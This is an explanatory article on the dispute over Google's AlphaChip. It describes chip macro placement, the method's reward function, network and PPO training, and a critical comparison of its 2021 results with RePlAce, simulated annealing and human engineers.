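# The AlphaChip controversy: Google's claim that reinforcement learning lays out chips better than people

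## How the blocks of a chip are laid out

AlphaChip is Google's machine-learning method for deciding where the large components of a computer chip should go. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers "in all key metrics", and that its layouts had been used in a recent generation of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own chip for AI. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, reported from its own tests that the method did not outperform existing ones. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the group had tested a "hamstrung version" of the method, and that AlphaChip had since been used in three more generations of TPU. After new tests with Google's updated code and more computing power,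 the San Diego group concluded in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) that human engineers and simulated annealing, a search method from 1983, still do better and need far fewer resources. The dispute matters beyond chip design because Google's AI models, including Gemini, depend on TPUs, as Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains. If Google is right, AI has for several years been improving the hardware that trains AI, though on the critics' account an older program would have done this job as well or better.

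### From code to factory

A chip is too big to lay out all at once, so designers divide it into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a compute core, and work on each one separately. Each block contains components of two very different sizes. Standard cells are logic gates and other tiny parts, which designers pick from a library that the factory supplies. Macros are large ready-made rectangles, most of them memory. A TPU block has up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, according to Mirhoseini and colleagues. Ariane, an open-source processor that both Google and its critics use as a test case, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells.

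Work on a block starts with logic design. Engineers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between registers and what happens to it on the way. Registers are small stores that hold a value from one clock tick to the next. RTL code doesn't specify the shape or position of anything on the chip.

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into gates. As *AutoEDA* (2025) describes it, a program converts the code into an abstract graph of simple logic operations, rearranges the graph to shorten its longest chains, and then matches the pieces to standard cells in the factory's library. The result is a netlist, a list of every component and the connections between them. Each connection is called a net and can join two or more components. A file of timing constraints accompanies the netlist and sets the speed the circuit has to reach. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic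 Electronic Design Automation* that an out-of-date constraints file can cause timing failures even when the netlist is present and correct.

Floorplanning is the first step that deals with geometry. Engineers set the block's outline, position the pins along its edge that connect it to neighbouring blocks, and choose a place for every macro. AlphaChip does the last of these jobs, which is called macro placement. Mirhoseini and colleagues call it "chip floorplanning", which is strictly a wider term. Engineers then add a grid of power lines. The next program receives the floorplan with the macros fixed in place and has to fit the standard cells around them.

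Standard-cell placement then gives every remaining component a coordinate. Clock-tree synthesis adds the wires and amplifiers that carry the clock signal to all the registers at nearly the same moment. Routing draws the other wires on the chip's layers of metal. The review *Physical Design* (2024) divides routing into a global pass, which finds a rough path for each net, and a detailed pass, which turns that path into exact pieces of metal.

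Once the drawing of the block is complete, layout software such as the open-source OpenROAD calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires and uses those figures to recompute the timing. It also checks that the drawing follows the factory's rules, such as those on the spacing between wires. When the whole design passes, the company sends the final file to the factory, a step called tape-out.

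Chip layout is less orderly than the sequence of steps suggests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *OpenLayout* that the stages depend tightly on one another. The floorplan limits where cells can go, and the positions of the cells determine how much room and time remain for the clock tree and the routing. Engineers may therefore discover a bad macro placement only several steps later, when the wires no longer fit, and may have to go back and move the macros.

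### What makes one layout better than another

Engineers judge a finished layout by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Power is the electricity the circuit consumes, and area is the silicon it takes up. Performance depends on timing. A signal that leaves one register has to reach the next before the clock ticks again, and the time to spare is its slack. If the clock ticks every 1,300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a signal that takes 1,250 picoseconds has a slack of 50, and one that takes 1,400 has a slack of minus 100.

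Worst negative slack (WNS) measures how late the latest path in the block is. Total negative slack (TNS) adds up the lateness of all the late paths. One layout can be better than another on WNS but worse on TNS. For example, one path that is 100 picoseconds late gives a WNS of 100 and a TNS of 100, while ten paths that are each 20 picoseconds late give a WNS of 20 and a TNS of 200. Google's papers print lateness as a positive number and the San Diego group prints it as a negative one, but in both groups' tables the figure closest to zero is the best.

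Two further measures, density and congestion, describe crowding. Density is the share of a region's area that components cover. Congestion compares the wiring a region needs with the wiring that fits there, usually with separate figures for horizontal and vertical wires. Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing and congestion as constraints, and power, area and wirelength as quantities to reduce. They write that, on the manufacturing process they used, a layout is unusable if its WNS is considerably above 150 picoseconds or its congestion is over 1%, however little power it consumes.

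Wirelength has a special place among these measures because it is quick to estimate and tends to go along with the others. Long wires slow signals down and use power. The usual estimate is half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL. For each net, a program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the net connects, and adds the rectangle's width to its height:

HPWL = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

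The layout's score is the sum over all nets. *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Google's version adds 1 to both the width and the height, and gives extra weight to nets with many connections.

A small example shows what the estimate captures and what it leaves out. The grid is three cells wide and two cells high, and three macros, A, B and C, fill one cell each. Net 1 joins A and B, and Net 2 joins all three.

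| Layout | A | B | C | HPWL of net 1 | HPWL of net 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | (1,1) | (2,1) | (3,1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Corner | (1,1) | (2,2) | (2,1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |

By this score the row is better than the corner layout, and no other arrangement of the three macros beats it. (Google's extra 1s would make the totals 7 and 8, which doesn't change the order.) Now suppose only one wire fits across the border between any two neighbouring cells. In the row, both nets have to get from A to B, so one must go up into the empty upper row, across, and down again. That takes three steps instead of one and makes the finished wiring 5 units long. In the corner layout, net 2 runs from A through C to B, and net 1 goes the other way round, through the empty cell above A. No border carries more than one wire, and the finished wiring is 4 units long, as estimated,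 which is shorter than the row's despite the row's better score.

Something similar happens in full-size circuits. Zhou and colleagues ran an existing placement program, EfficientPlace, on a standard test circuit and tracked the best layout it had found so far. As that layout's HPWL fell, its congestion did not fall steadily. They estimated congestion from the density of wires without routing the circuit, so the result compares one estimate with another. It is still a reason not to assume that the layout with the lowest HPWL is the best one.

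### Why the problem is hard

Macro placement is NP-hard, as Cheng and colleagues note. In practice, this means nobody knows a method that finds the best layout for every large circuit in a reasonable time. Placement programs therefore look for a good layout, which may not be the best one.

Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10^2,500 ways to put 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells, compared with 10^360 possible states in the board game Go. These figures are correct, but a large number of arrangements doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A list of 1,000 names has just as many possible orders, and a laptop can sort it in an instant because comparing any two names shows which goes first. No such simple test exists for placement, because moving one macro changes the best positions for many others, and the effect on the finished chip is hard to predict.

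That effect is also slow to measure. To learn how good a macro placement is, an engineer has to run the commercial design software to place the standard cells and complete much of the remaining flow. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) reports that this takes many hours and sometimes more than a day, and the 2021 paper gives a figure of up to 72 hours. A learning program needs tens of thousands of examples, and 10,000 evaluations run in sequence at one day each would take about 27 years.

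Automatic placers therefore work with a proxy cost, a score that a computer can calculate quickly from quantities such as HPWL, density and estimated congestion. The result depends heavily on how well this score tracks the quality of the finished chip. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) write in *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if it tracks badly, "we are solving the wrong problem". Later steps make a good match harder to achieve, because the design software keeps improving the layout and may repair one weakness in a macro placement while leaving another. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) raised this point in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* against an earlier attempt to predict rule violations from the positions of macros alone.

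### How engineers placed macros before 2020

Until the mid-1960s engineers laid out every circuit by hand, according to a chronology by Lienig (2022), who wrote a standard textbook with two of AlphaChip's later critics, Andrew Kahng and Igor Markov. Software now places almost all standard cells, which are so small that a program can treat them as points without much error. Macros are too big for that, and human experts remained serious competitors to software in placing them. An engineer places the macros, runs the design software, waits for the results, and then accepts the layout, revises it, or asks the logic designers to change the code. One rule of thumb is to line the macros up around the edge of the block and leave the middle open for standard cells. Google's authors say this work takes months for a modern chip. The engineers who supplied layouts to Cheng and colleagues needed less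 than 12 hours for each circuit, though those were open test designs, not products meant for manufacture.

Simulated annealing automates trial and error. The program starts from some layout and makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. If the cost goes down, it keeps the change. If the cost goes up by an amount Δ, it may still keep the change, with probability e^(−Δ/T). T is called the "temperature" because the method is named after annealing, the slow cooling of hot metal, and it starts high and falls during the search. In the example above, going from the row to the corner raises the HPWL by 1. The program would accept that change about 61% of the time at a temperature of 2, and less than 1% of the time at 0.2. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search escape from layouts that no single small change can improve.

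Annealing can optimize for any measure that a computer can calculate, including congestion. In their 2020 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that it finds good layouts but call it very slow, hard to spread over many processors, and unable to handle circuits from the 1990s onward. These criticisms are strongest when annealing has to move every component of a circuit. Cheng and colleagues group the standard cells into clusters and use annealing only for the macros, which number a few hundred at most in their test circuits.

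Analytical placers move all the components at once. They replace wirelength with a smooth formula, so that calculus gives the direction in which each component should move to shorten the wires. This alone would pull all the components into a heap. ePlace, a program from 2015, prevents this by treating each component as an electric charge proportional to its area, so that crowded components push one another apart. RePlAce, an academic program from 2019, refines the idea by adjusting the repulsion region by region. It is fast, running in under an hour on a single processor on Google's TPU blocks.

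Mirhoseini and colleagues object that such programs can optimize only smooth functions, and that congestion and timing violations are not smooth. The difficulty is real, but it does not limit every program of this kind. According to NVIDIA, placers that handle macros and standard cells together can take congestion and timing into account in their numerical objective, and commercial tools already use this approach.

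One of those commercial tools is the Concurrent Macro Placer, or CMP. Cadence, one of the main sellers of chip-design software, has included it in its layout program Innovus since the 2019 versions. CMP places the macros and the standard cells at the same time, so it can adjust each to the other, whereas a program that fixes the macros first has to estimate where the cells should go.

### Reinforcement learning

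Reinforcement learning trains a program through trial and reward, without examples of correct answers. Goldie and Mirhoseini explain it with Go, where the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks a move in each state, which in modern systems is a neural network. At first the network plays more or less at random. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts it to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. In macro placement, the state is a partly filled layout, and an action puts the next macro in a free cell of the grid. The reward comes at the end and is higher when the proxy cost is lower. Annealing and RePlAce start from scratch on each new circuit, whereas a trained network can in principle use what it learned from earlier ones. Google's case for AlphaChip depends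 heavily on the claim that it does.

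## How Google's reinforcement-learning method places a chip

AlphaChip's neural network only chooses a grid cell for the next macro. Fixed rules and older programs do everything else, from preparing the netlist to scoring the result. Google's researchers described the method in their 2020 preprint and, with some changes, in their 2021 paper in *Nature*.

### Clusters, grid and order

A TPU block has millions of standard cells, and placing each one separately would make scoring a trial layout far too slow. Google therefore uses hMETIS, a partitioning program from 1998, to group the cells into a few thousand clusters with few connections between them. The method then treats each cluster as a single component. hMETIS can produce clusters of very unequal size, and *That Chip Has Sailed* says Google evened them out using a rough placement from the synthesis stage. The San Diego group later questioned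 this step, and Google has since dropped it from production.

The program then divides the block into a grid of at most 128 rows and 128 columns. It compares possible grids and prefers those that waste little space when the macros are packed in. Mirhoseini and colleagues used an average of about 30 rows and 30 columns, or about 900 cells. The centre of each macro goes on the centre of a cell, so a coarser grid leaves fewer positions to choose from but makes placement less precise.

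The method places macros in a fixed order, largest first, because a large macro placed late might not fit. Among macros of equal size, the order follows the connections in the netlist, which may help the network learn to put connected macros near one another. All 133 macros on Ariane are memories of the same size, so their connections determine the whole order. Google's researchers considered letting the network choose the order too, but decided against it because the network would then have had to choose both a macro and a position at every step.

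### Placing the macros

For each macro, the network assigns a probability to every cell of the grid. Many cells are illegal because placing the macro there would overlap another macro, cover an area reserved for clock wiring, or push the density above a limit, which Google set at 0.6. The program rules these cells out by multiplying the probabilities by a mask, a table with a 1 for each legal cell and a 0 for each illegal one. In the 2021 version, the program then picks a cell at random, weighted by the remaining probabilities. The 2020 version picked the most probable legal cell.

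Suppose macro A already sits in cell (1,1) of the grid from the earlier example, which is three cells wide and two high. For macro B, an untrained network might give that occupied cell a probability of 0.40, cell (2,1) 0.30, cells (3,1) and (1,2) 0.10 each, and the last two cells 0.05 each. The mask sets the 0.40 to zero. The other probabilities add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 makes them add up to 1 again. Cell (2,1) now has a probability of 0.50, two cells have 0.17 and two have 0.08. For macro C, the mask will remove the two cells that A and B occupy.

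A program could instead allow illegal layouts and punish them with a very low reward. Goldie and Mirhoseini warn in their 2020 paper on placement that if all the early layouts are illegal, they all get the same punishment, and the network has nothing to learn from. When Jiang, Songhori and colleagues tried training without the mask in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the network took a very long time just to learn not to put macros on top of each other, "let alone improving the circuit performance". AlphaChip therefore relies mainly on the mask, rather than on training, to prevent overlaps.

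Once the last macro is in place, a force-directed method positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull harder the longer they are and the more wires they represent, and it makes overlapping components repel one another. The clusters move step by step in the direction of the total force, and the method limits the length of each step to keep them from swinging back and forth.

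This was one of the weaker parts of the original method. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with DREAMPlace, an analytical placer of the kind AlphaChip was meant to beat. DREAMPlace speeds up RePlAce's calculations with machine-learning software. On four confidential circuits with between 768 and 1,026 macros each, the change shortened the wires by about 2% on average and the training time by 7%. Google now recommends DREAMPlace for this step of AlphaChip's training.

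### The reward

Only now does the program score the layout. The reward is

R = −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

The sum in brackets is the proxy cost. The reward is zero for every move before the last. In the 2020 preprint, density was only a limit and did not appear in the sum.

Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate, scaled so that it can be added to the other terms. The estimate treats all the wires of a cluster as starting at the cluster's centre. To estimate congestion, the program routes each net by a simple fixed rule and adds up how much of each grid cell's space for horizontal and vertical wires the routes use. It then smooths these figures over neighbouring cells and averages the most crowded tenth.

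The row and corner layouts from the earlier example show how the terms combine. Their half-perimeter totals, 3 and 4, are scaled by dividing by 10, which is the number of nets (2) times the sum of the grid's width and height (5). Congestion is the number of wires crossing the busiest border between two cells, assuming that the nets in the row run straight and those in the corner layout take separate routes. Density is the filled share of the grid, and the example ignores the limit of 0.6 per cell.

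| Layout | Wirelength | Congestion | Density | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | −(0.3 + 0.02 + 0.005) = −0.325 |
| Corner | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | −(0.4 + 0.01 + 0.005) = −0.415 |

The row earns the higher reward, although its finished wiring would be longer. A network trained on this reward would learn to build the row. The corner layout would earn the higher reward only if congestion had a weight of more than 0.1.

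Congestion makes up a larger share of the cost in a real block than in this example, because the scaled wirelength is much smaller. In the 2020 preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues list a wirelength of 0.047 and a congestion of 0.87 for AlphaChip's layout of one TPU block. With a weight of 0.01, congestion adds 0.0087, or about 16% of the cost.

The best congestion weight is not obvious in advance. In the 2021 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues tried several on one TPU block and measured the results with a commercial design tool. The best compromise was 0.1, ten times the weight they give for their experiments in general. At that setting, congestion was low, the wires were not much longer, and the timing was better. Among other things, Google and the San Diego group disagree about how well the proxy cost predicts the quality of a finished layout.

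### The neural network

The network has to turn a netlist, which can have any number of components, into a description of fixed size. Google built an encoder for this, a graph neural network called Edge-GNN. Its input is a graph whose nodes are the macros and the clusters. Nodes that connect directly have a link of weight 1. The weight halves with each register between them, and nodes separated by more than four registers have no link.

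Each node starts with a list of 32 numbers that the encoder calculates from its type, size, position and connections. The encoder then repeats two calculations:

link(i, j) = f(node i, node j, weight of the link)

node i = average of link(i, j) over all neighbours j

Here f is a small neural network layer. It takes in 65 numbers, 32 for each of the two nodes and one for the weight, and outputs 32. After one round, a macro's numbers depend on its direct neighbours, and after two rounds also on the neighbours of those neighbours. Google's researchers noticed that the trained system tends to put macros from the same data path close together, which is good for timing. They hypothesize that such macros end up with similar numbers and therefore get similar positions.

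The encoder passes on an average over all the links, which describes the whole circuit; the numbers that represent the next macro; and general data such as the grid size and the chip's wiring capacity. Another layer merges these into one description of the current state. Two separate parts of the network, called heads, use this description.

The policy head produces the probabilities. It starts with a 4 by 4 map and doubles the resolution five times, to 128 by 128, with one value per cell. If a block's grid is smaller than that, the mask hides the cells outside it. The value head predicts, as a single number, the reward that the finished layout will get.

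Google first trained the encoder on a simpler task. The researchers collected 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, and trained a network to predict the wirelength and congestion of each. To get bad layouts as well as good ones, they saved layouts that a basic placement network produced early and late in its training. They reasoned that a network is unlikely to produce good layouts of an unfamiliar circuit if it can't distinguish them from bad ones. After training, they removed the final prediction layer and used the rest of the network as the encoder.

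### Why a single late reward is expensive

Placing macros is technically a single decision, because nothing happens on the chip between one placement and the next, whereas in Go the opponent replies to every move. Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge this and say they split the decision into a sequence to make the constraints easier to handle. For example, the mask can rule out illegal cells at each step.

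With only one reward at the end, however, the training procedure has to work out which moves deserve the credit. On Ariane, one reward covers 133 choices. If the layout is poor, the reward doesn't show whether the fifth macro or the hundredth was in the wrong place, and it counts against good choices as well as bad ones. The effect of one choice becomes visible only over many layouts in which the other choices vary. The value head helps, because a drop in its prediction after a macro is placed suggests that the macro is in the wrong place. But the value head has to learn from the same late rewards.

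Google trains the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. PPO generates a batch of layouts with the current policy, then makes each move more probable if the result was better than the value head predicted and less probable if it was worse. It also limits how much each update can gain from changing a move's probability, so that a few lucky or unlucky layouts don't change the policy too much.

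In symbols, PPO maximizes the average over all moves of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the move turned out. The ratio r is the move's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good move had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the next batch.

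This takes tens of thousands of example layouts according to the 2021 paper, and hundreds of thousands according to the 2020 preprint. According to both, calculating the reward should ideally take a few milliseconds. Groeneveld, who outlines the method as an outsider in conference slides, estimates about one second for each round of placing and scoring, and roughly 25,000 rounds in six hours. For a circuit with 133 macros, that would mean choosing a cell for a macro more than three million times.

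Other methods get more information from each calculation. RePlAce's smooth formula shows which direction to move every component at every step, and simulated annealing shows whether each small change helped. AlphaChip needs only a final number, which can be calculated in any way, so it can include congestion without a smooth approximation, but it also needs many more trials.

Google could have rewarded the agent during placement. Goldie and Mirhoseini point out that a program can measure how wirelength and congestion change as each component is placed. But these partial scores have a weakness in this method, because many of the wires lead to standard cells, which are placed only after the last macro.

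### Pre-training

To reduce the computation needed for each chip, Google mainly relies on pre-training, which shares learning across many chips. Pre-training uses the same procedure as ordinary training, but on a set of blocks, and aims for the highest average reward across the set. For the main results in the 2021 paper, pre-training used 20 TPU blocks and took 48 hours.

Engineers can then use the network on a new block without further training ("zero-shot" use), and it produces a layout in less than a second. For a better layout, they fine-tune it by continuing its training on that block alone. Google allowed up to six hours for this and stopped early if two hours passed without an improvement of at least 0.5%.

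Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the benefit of pre-training on four TPU blocks and on Ariane, each time leaving the target block out of the pre-training set. Networks trained from scratch had a higher proxy cost after 24 hours than pre-trained ones after 12 hours of fine-tuning. According to the summary of the training curves in *That Chip Has Sailed*, a policy trained from scratch on Ariane took 48 hours to approach the level the pre-trained one reached in six. Eight fine-tuning runs on Ariane with different random starting points gave nearly the same proxy cost, with a standard deviation of 0.0022, so luck is unlikely to explain such a gap.

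Pictures of the layouts also suggest that the network learned something general about layouts during pre-training. In their 2020 blog post, Goldie and Mirhoseini describe how the pre-trained policy puts Ariane's macros near the edges from the beginning, as human engineers often do. The policy that starts from scratch places macros at random at first and takes many hours to reach the same arrangement.

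The eightfold saving on Ariane excludes pre-training. Pre-training on 20 graphics processors (GPUs) for 48 hours takes 960 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning on 16 GPUs for six hours takes 96. If training from scratch also used 16 GPUs, 48 hours would take 768 GPU-hours. Pre-training once and fine-tuning for each block would then take more GPU-hours than training from scratch for one block (1,056 against 768) but fewer for two (1,152 against 1,536), and a chip has dozens of blocks.

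*Circuit Training*, Guadarrama's slides on Google's released code, shows a much larger reduction in training, from tens of thousands of iterations from scratch to only hundreds after pre-training. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for the method in general, not tied to a particular circuit. The Ariane curves are better evidence because they compare two runs on the same block.

Google trained the network on sets of 2, 5 and 20 blocks. The larger sets gave better layouts of an unseen TPU block, both before fine-tuning and after equal amounts of it. With only two blocks, the network soon began to overfit to their peculiarities, and its layouts of the test block got worse.

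All these comparisons use the proxy cost, so they show that pre-training helps the network reduce that cost, but they don't directly show that the finished chips are better. Most of them also test the network on TPU blocks after training it on other TPU blocks. The exception is Ariane, a general-purpose processor, whose result is the paper's strongest sign that pre-training carries over to a different kind of circuit. When Google released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks in 2024, it advised outside users to pre-train on their own blocks for the best results, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

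### Computing power

Training is split into two jobs that run at the same time on different machines. *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (Mirhoseini and Goldie, 2022) calls them actors and learners. Actors, or experience collectors, use a copy of the current policy to place macros and record the moves and rewards. Learners run on GPUs and use those records to update the network.

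For fine-tuning, the 2021 paper lists 16 workers, each with one GPU and ten ordinary processors (CPUs). Google's researchers count a GPU as roughly ten CPUs, so six hours of fine-tuning comes to 1,920 CPU-hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* describes the same set-up as 16 GPUs and 512 experience collectors, or 32 per GPU. The GPU and collector counts became important when other groups tried to repeat the work with less hardware.

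In a 2022 follow-up, *Scalability and Generalization of Circuit Training for Chip Floorplanning*, Summer Yue and colleagues at Google trained the released version of the method on Ariane with different numbers of GPUs, up to eight. The code gives an illegal layout a return of −2, and higher returns are better. Guadarrama reports that going from one GPU to eight cut the time to reach a return of −1.5 by 30%. Only the run with eight GPUs reached the best return in the experiment, −1.07.

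Extra GPUs are an inefficient way to produce a mediocre layout, because eight GPUs take 70% as long as one and so use 5.6 times as many GPU-hours. But the method needed the extra GPUs to reach the target for the best layouts. This result supports Google's argument that testing the method with too little hardware can make it look worse than it is. The test used at most eight GPUs, half the number in the 2021 paper, so it doesn't show how much the other eight would add.

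### From the grid to the finished layout

When training stops, a simple program shifts each macro from its grid position to the nearest place that fits the block's power lines. The clusters are then no longer needed, and a commercial design tool places the real standard cells using Google's normal production settings.

The network also can't flip a macro, although flipping can bring its connections closer to the components they lead to. For the TPU described in the 2021 paper, Google therefore added a round of simulated annealing after the reinforcement learning. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, the annealing shortened the wires by another 1.07% on average and barely changed congestion. It brought the total running time to about eight hours. Google later replaced it with a simpler procedure that tries orientations in a few minutes, and reports no loss of quality.

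## The 2021 Nature results and their baselines

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues claim that AlphaChip takes less than six hours to produce layouts that are "superior or comparable" to the work of human engineers "in all key metrics", among which they list power, performance and area. Most of the evidence is in one table, which compares AlphaChip with RePlAce and with Google's own engineers on five TPU blocks.

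### The main table

AlphaChip's entries come from the network pre-trained on 20 other TPU blocks and then fine-tuned on each test block. After AlphaChip or RePlAce had placed the macros, a commercial design tool placed the standard cells around them and found rough paths for the wires, using the same settings for both. The figures therefore describe unfinished layouts, before clock-tree synthesis and detailed routing. Lower is better in every column.

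| Block | Method | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Congestion, horizontal / vertical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RePlAce | 374 | 233.7 | 1.693 | 3.70 | 52.14 | 1.82 / 0.06 |
| 1 | Engineers | 136 | 47.6 | 1.681 | 3.74 | 51.12 | 0.13 / 0.03 |
| 1 | AlphaChip | 84 | 23.3 | 1.682 | 3.59 | 51.29 | 0.34 / 0.03 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 97 | 6.6 | 0.786 | 3.52 | 61.07 | 1.58 / 0.06 |
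| 2 | Engineers | 75 | 98.1 | 0.830 | 3.56 | 62.92 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| 2 | AlphaChip | 59 | 170.0 | 0.695 | 3.13 | 59.11 | 0.45 / 0.03 |
| 3 | RePlAce | 193 | 3.9 | 0.867 | 1.36 | 18.84 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| 3 | Engineers | 18 | 0.2 | 0.870 | 1.42 | 20.74 | 0.22 / 0.07 |
| 3 | AlphaChip | 11 | 2.2 | 0.868 | 1.38 | 20.80 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| 4 | RePlAce | 58 | 11.2 | 0.944 | 2.21 | 27.37 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| 4 | Engineers | 58 | 17.9 | 0.948 | 2.17 | 29.16 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
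| 4 | AlphaChip | 52 | 0.7 | 0.943 | 2.21 | 28.50 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| 5 | RePlAce | 156 | 254.6 | 1.477 | 3.24 | 31.83 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| 5 | Engineers | 107 | 97.2 | 1.481 | 3.23 | 37.99 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| 5 | AlphaChip | 68 | 141.0 | 1.472 | 3.28 | 36.59 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

"Superior or comparable" is a fair description of AlphaChip's results on Block 1. Its most delayed signal arrives 84 ps late, compared with 136 ps in the engineers' layout, and it uses 4% less power. The engineers' layout has shorter wires and a smaller area, but by less than 0.4% in each case.

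The results for Block 2 are more mixed. AlphaChip has the lowest power, the shortest wires and the best WNS, but also the worst TNS, at 170 ns, compared with 98.1 ns for the engineers and 6.6 ns for RePlAce. No path in AlphaChip's layout is more than 59 ps late, so at least about 2,900 paths must be late for the total to reach 170 ns. RePlAce's worst path is 97 ps late, but about 70 late paths could account for its total.

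On Block 5, RePlAce's wires are 13% shorter than AlphaChip's and 16% shorter than the engineers', though its timing is the worst of the three. RePlAce also has the shortest wires on Blocks 3 and 4. AlphaChip beats RePlAce mainly on timing and, on the first two blocks, on congestion.

AlphaChip has better WNS than the engineers on all five blocks. It has lower power on three blocks and shorter wires on three, and where it loses on either measure, the gap is under 2%. However, the engineers have better TNS on three blocks. The difference is only 2 ns on Block 3, but AlphaChip's TNS is 73% higher on Block 2 and 45% higher on Block 5, so the claim about "all key metrics" is too strong.

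In the body of the paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues make a weaker claim, that AlphaChip's layouts meet the timing and congestion requirements and match or beat the engineers' on area, power and wirelength. This fits the table better. But they give a limit for WNS and not for TNS, so readers can't tell whether a TNS of 170 ns was acceptable.

The area column is hard to interpret. The outline is fixed in advance, so no placement method can make the block itself smaller. The figures are probably the total area of the components, which can change because the design tool inserts amplifiers and larger cells to speed up late signals. On four blocks, AlphaChip and the engineers differ by less than 0.6%. On Block 2, AlphaChip's area is 16% smaller, and Mirhoseini and colleagues don't explain why. The 2021 paper lists area among the metrics to optimize, but Google's *That Chip Has Sailed* says that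 AlphaChip treats area as a hard constraint and does not optimize for it. Apart from Block 2, the area figures are little help in judging the method.

### RePlAce

Mirhoseini and colleagues rejected three of RePlAce's five layouts as unusable because their WNS was considerably above 150 ps or their congestion was above 1%. They write that later design steps can't make such layouts meet the timing requirements. RePlAce's layout of Block 1 fails on both measures, Block 2 on congestion (1.58%), and Block 3 on WNS (193 ps). They apparently considered Block 5's WNS of 156 ps close enough to the limit. All the layouts from AlphaChip and the engineers meet both criteria.

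In the 2020 preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues had set a timing limit of 100 ps and rejected the same three layouts. A strict 100 ps limit would also have ruled out the engineers' 136 ps layout of Block 1, which Google had used in a real TPU. AlphaChip's worst figure is 84 ps, so raising the limit did not help it.

Mirhoseini and colleagues used the OpenROAD project's version of RePlAce, based on code from 9 January 2020. They kept the default settings except for the density limit, which they lowered from 1.0 to 0.6 because this improved RePlAce's results. They gave it the same clusters of standard cells that AlphaChip works with. They did not use its timing-driven mode, although two of the three rejected layouts failed on timing.

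In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov, a chip-design researcher who once worked at Google, objects to giving RePlAce clusters. He argues that it works best with millions of small components, and that a few thousand large clusters are harder to arrange without overlaps. He adds that RePlAce has a congestion-driven mode, which might have helped with the other ground for rejection. Google's researchers reply that RePlAce's results improved when they gave it the clusters, and that before publication they checked its settings with Andrew Kahng, one of its developers.

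Google did run the test behind the reply about clusters, but the paper has no figures for RePlAce without clusters. The authors give no reason for leaving the timing-driven mode off. RePlAce was probably still the weaker method. As Markov acknowledges, it also lost to AlphaChip in the San Diego group's later tests because its layouts were harder to route. The margin was much smaller than in Google's table.

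### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing does not appear in the main table. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared it with AlphaChip only on estimated wirelength and congestion, two parts of the proxy cost, so they published no timing or power results for the simulated annealing layouts.

Their annealing program chose with equal probability between swapping two macros, shifting one to a neighbouring position, and flipping one. After as many moves as there were macros, the force-directed method placed the clusters again. A macro could travel far across the block in one move only by swapping places with another macro.

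Google's researchers ran simulated annealing 80 times on each block, using eight starting temperatures, two search lengths and five random seeds, and reported the best result. Each run used two processors for 18 hours, for a total of 2,880 CPU-hours per block, against at most 1,920 for AlphaChip's fine-tuning. Annealing's layouts still had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion on average than AlphaChip's. In the preprint's block-by-block figures, the wirelength gap ranged from 2% on Block 1 to 29% on Block 3.

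By these totals, annealing had more compute, but it was divided among 80 separate searches of 36 CPU-hours each instead of going to one long search. The comparison also leaves out pre-training, which took another 19,200 CPU-hours if a GPU again counts as ten CPUs. With pre-training included, AlphaChip used up to 28,800 CPU-hours on the five test blocks together, and annealing used 14,400. AlphaChip saves 960 CPU-hours on each block, so Google would have to place 20 blocks to make up for pre-training. A company that designs a new TPU every year or two can place that many, unlike an outside group testing the method on a handful of circuits.

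The choice of moves affected annealing's results more than the computing budget did. When researchers at Google, and later in San Diego, added moves that shift macros longer distances, annealing beat AlphaChip.

### Engineers and commercial software

The engineers' layouts are the ones Google used in the previous generation of TPU. Mirhoseini and colleagues used the TPU team's figures for its best layouts instead of measuring the layouts themselves. The TPU team may have used a slightly different version of the design tool.

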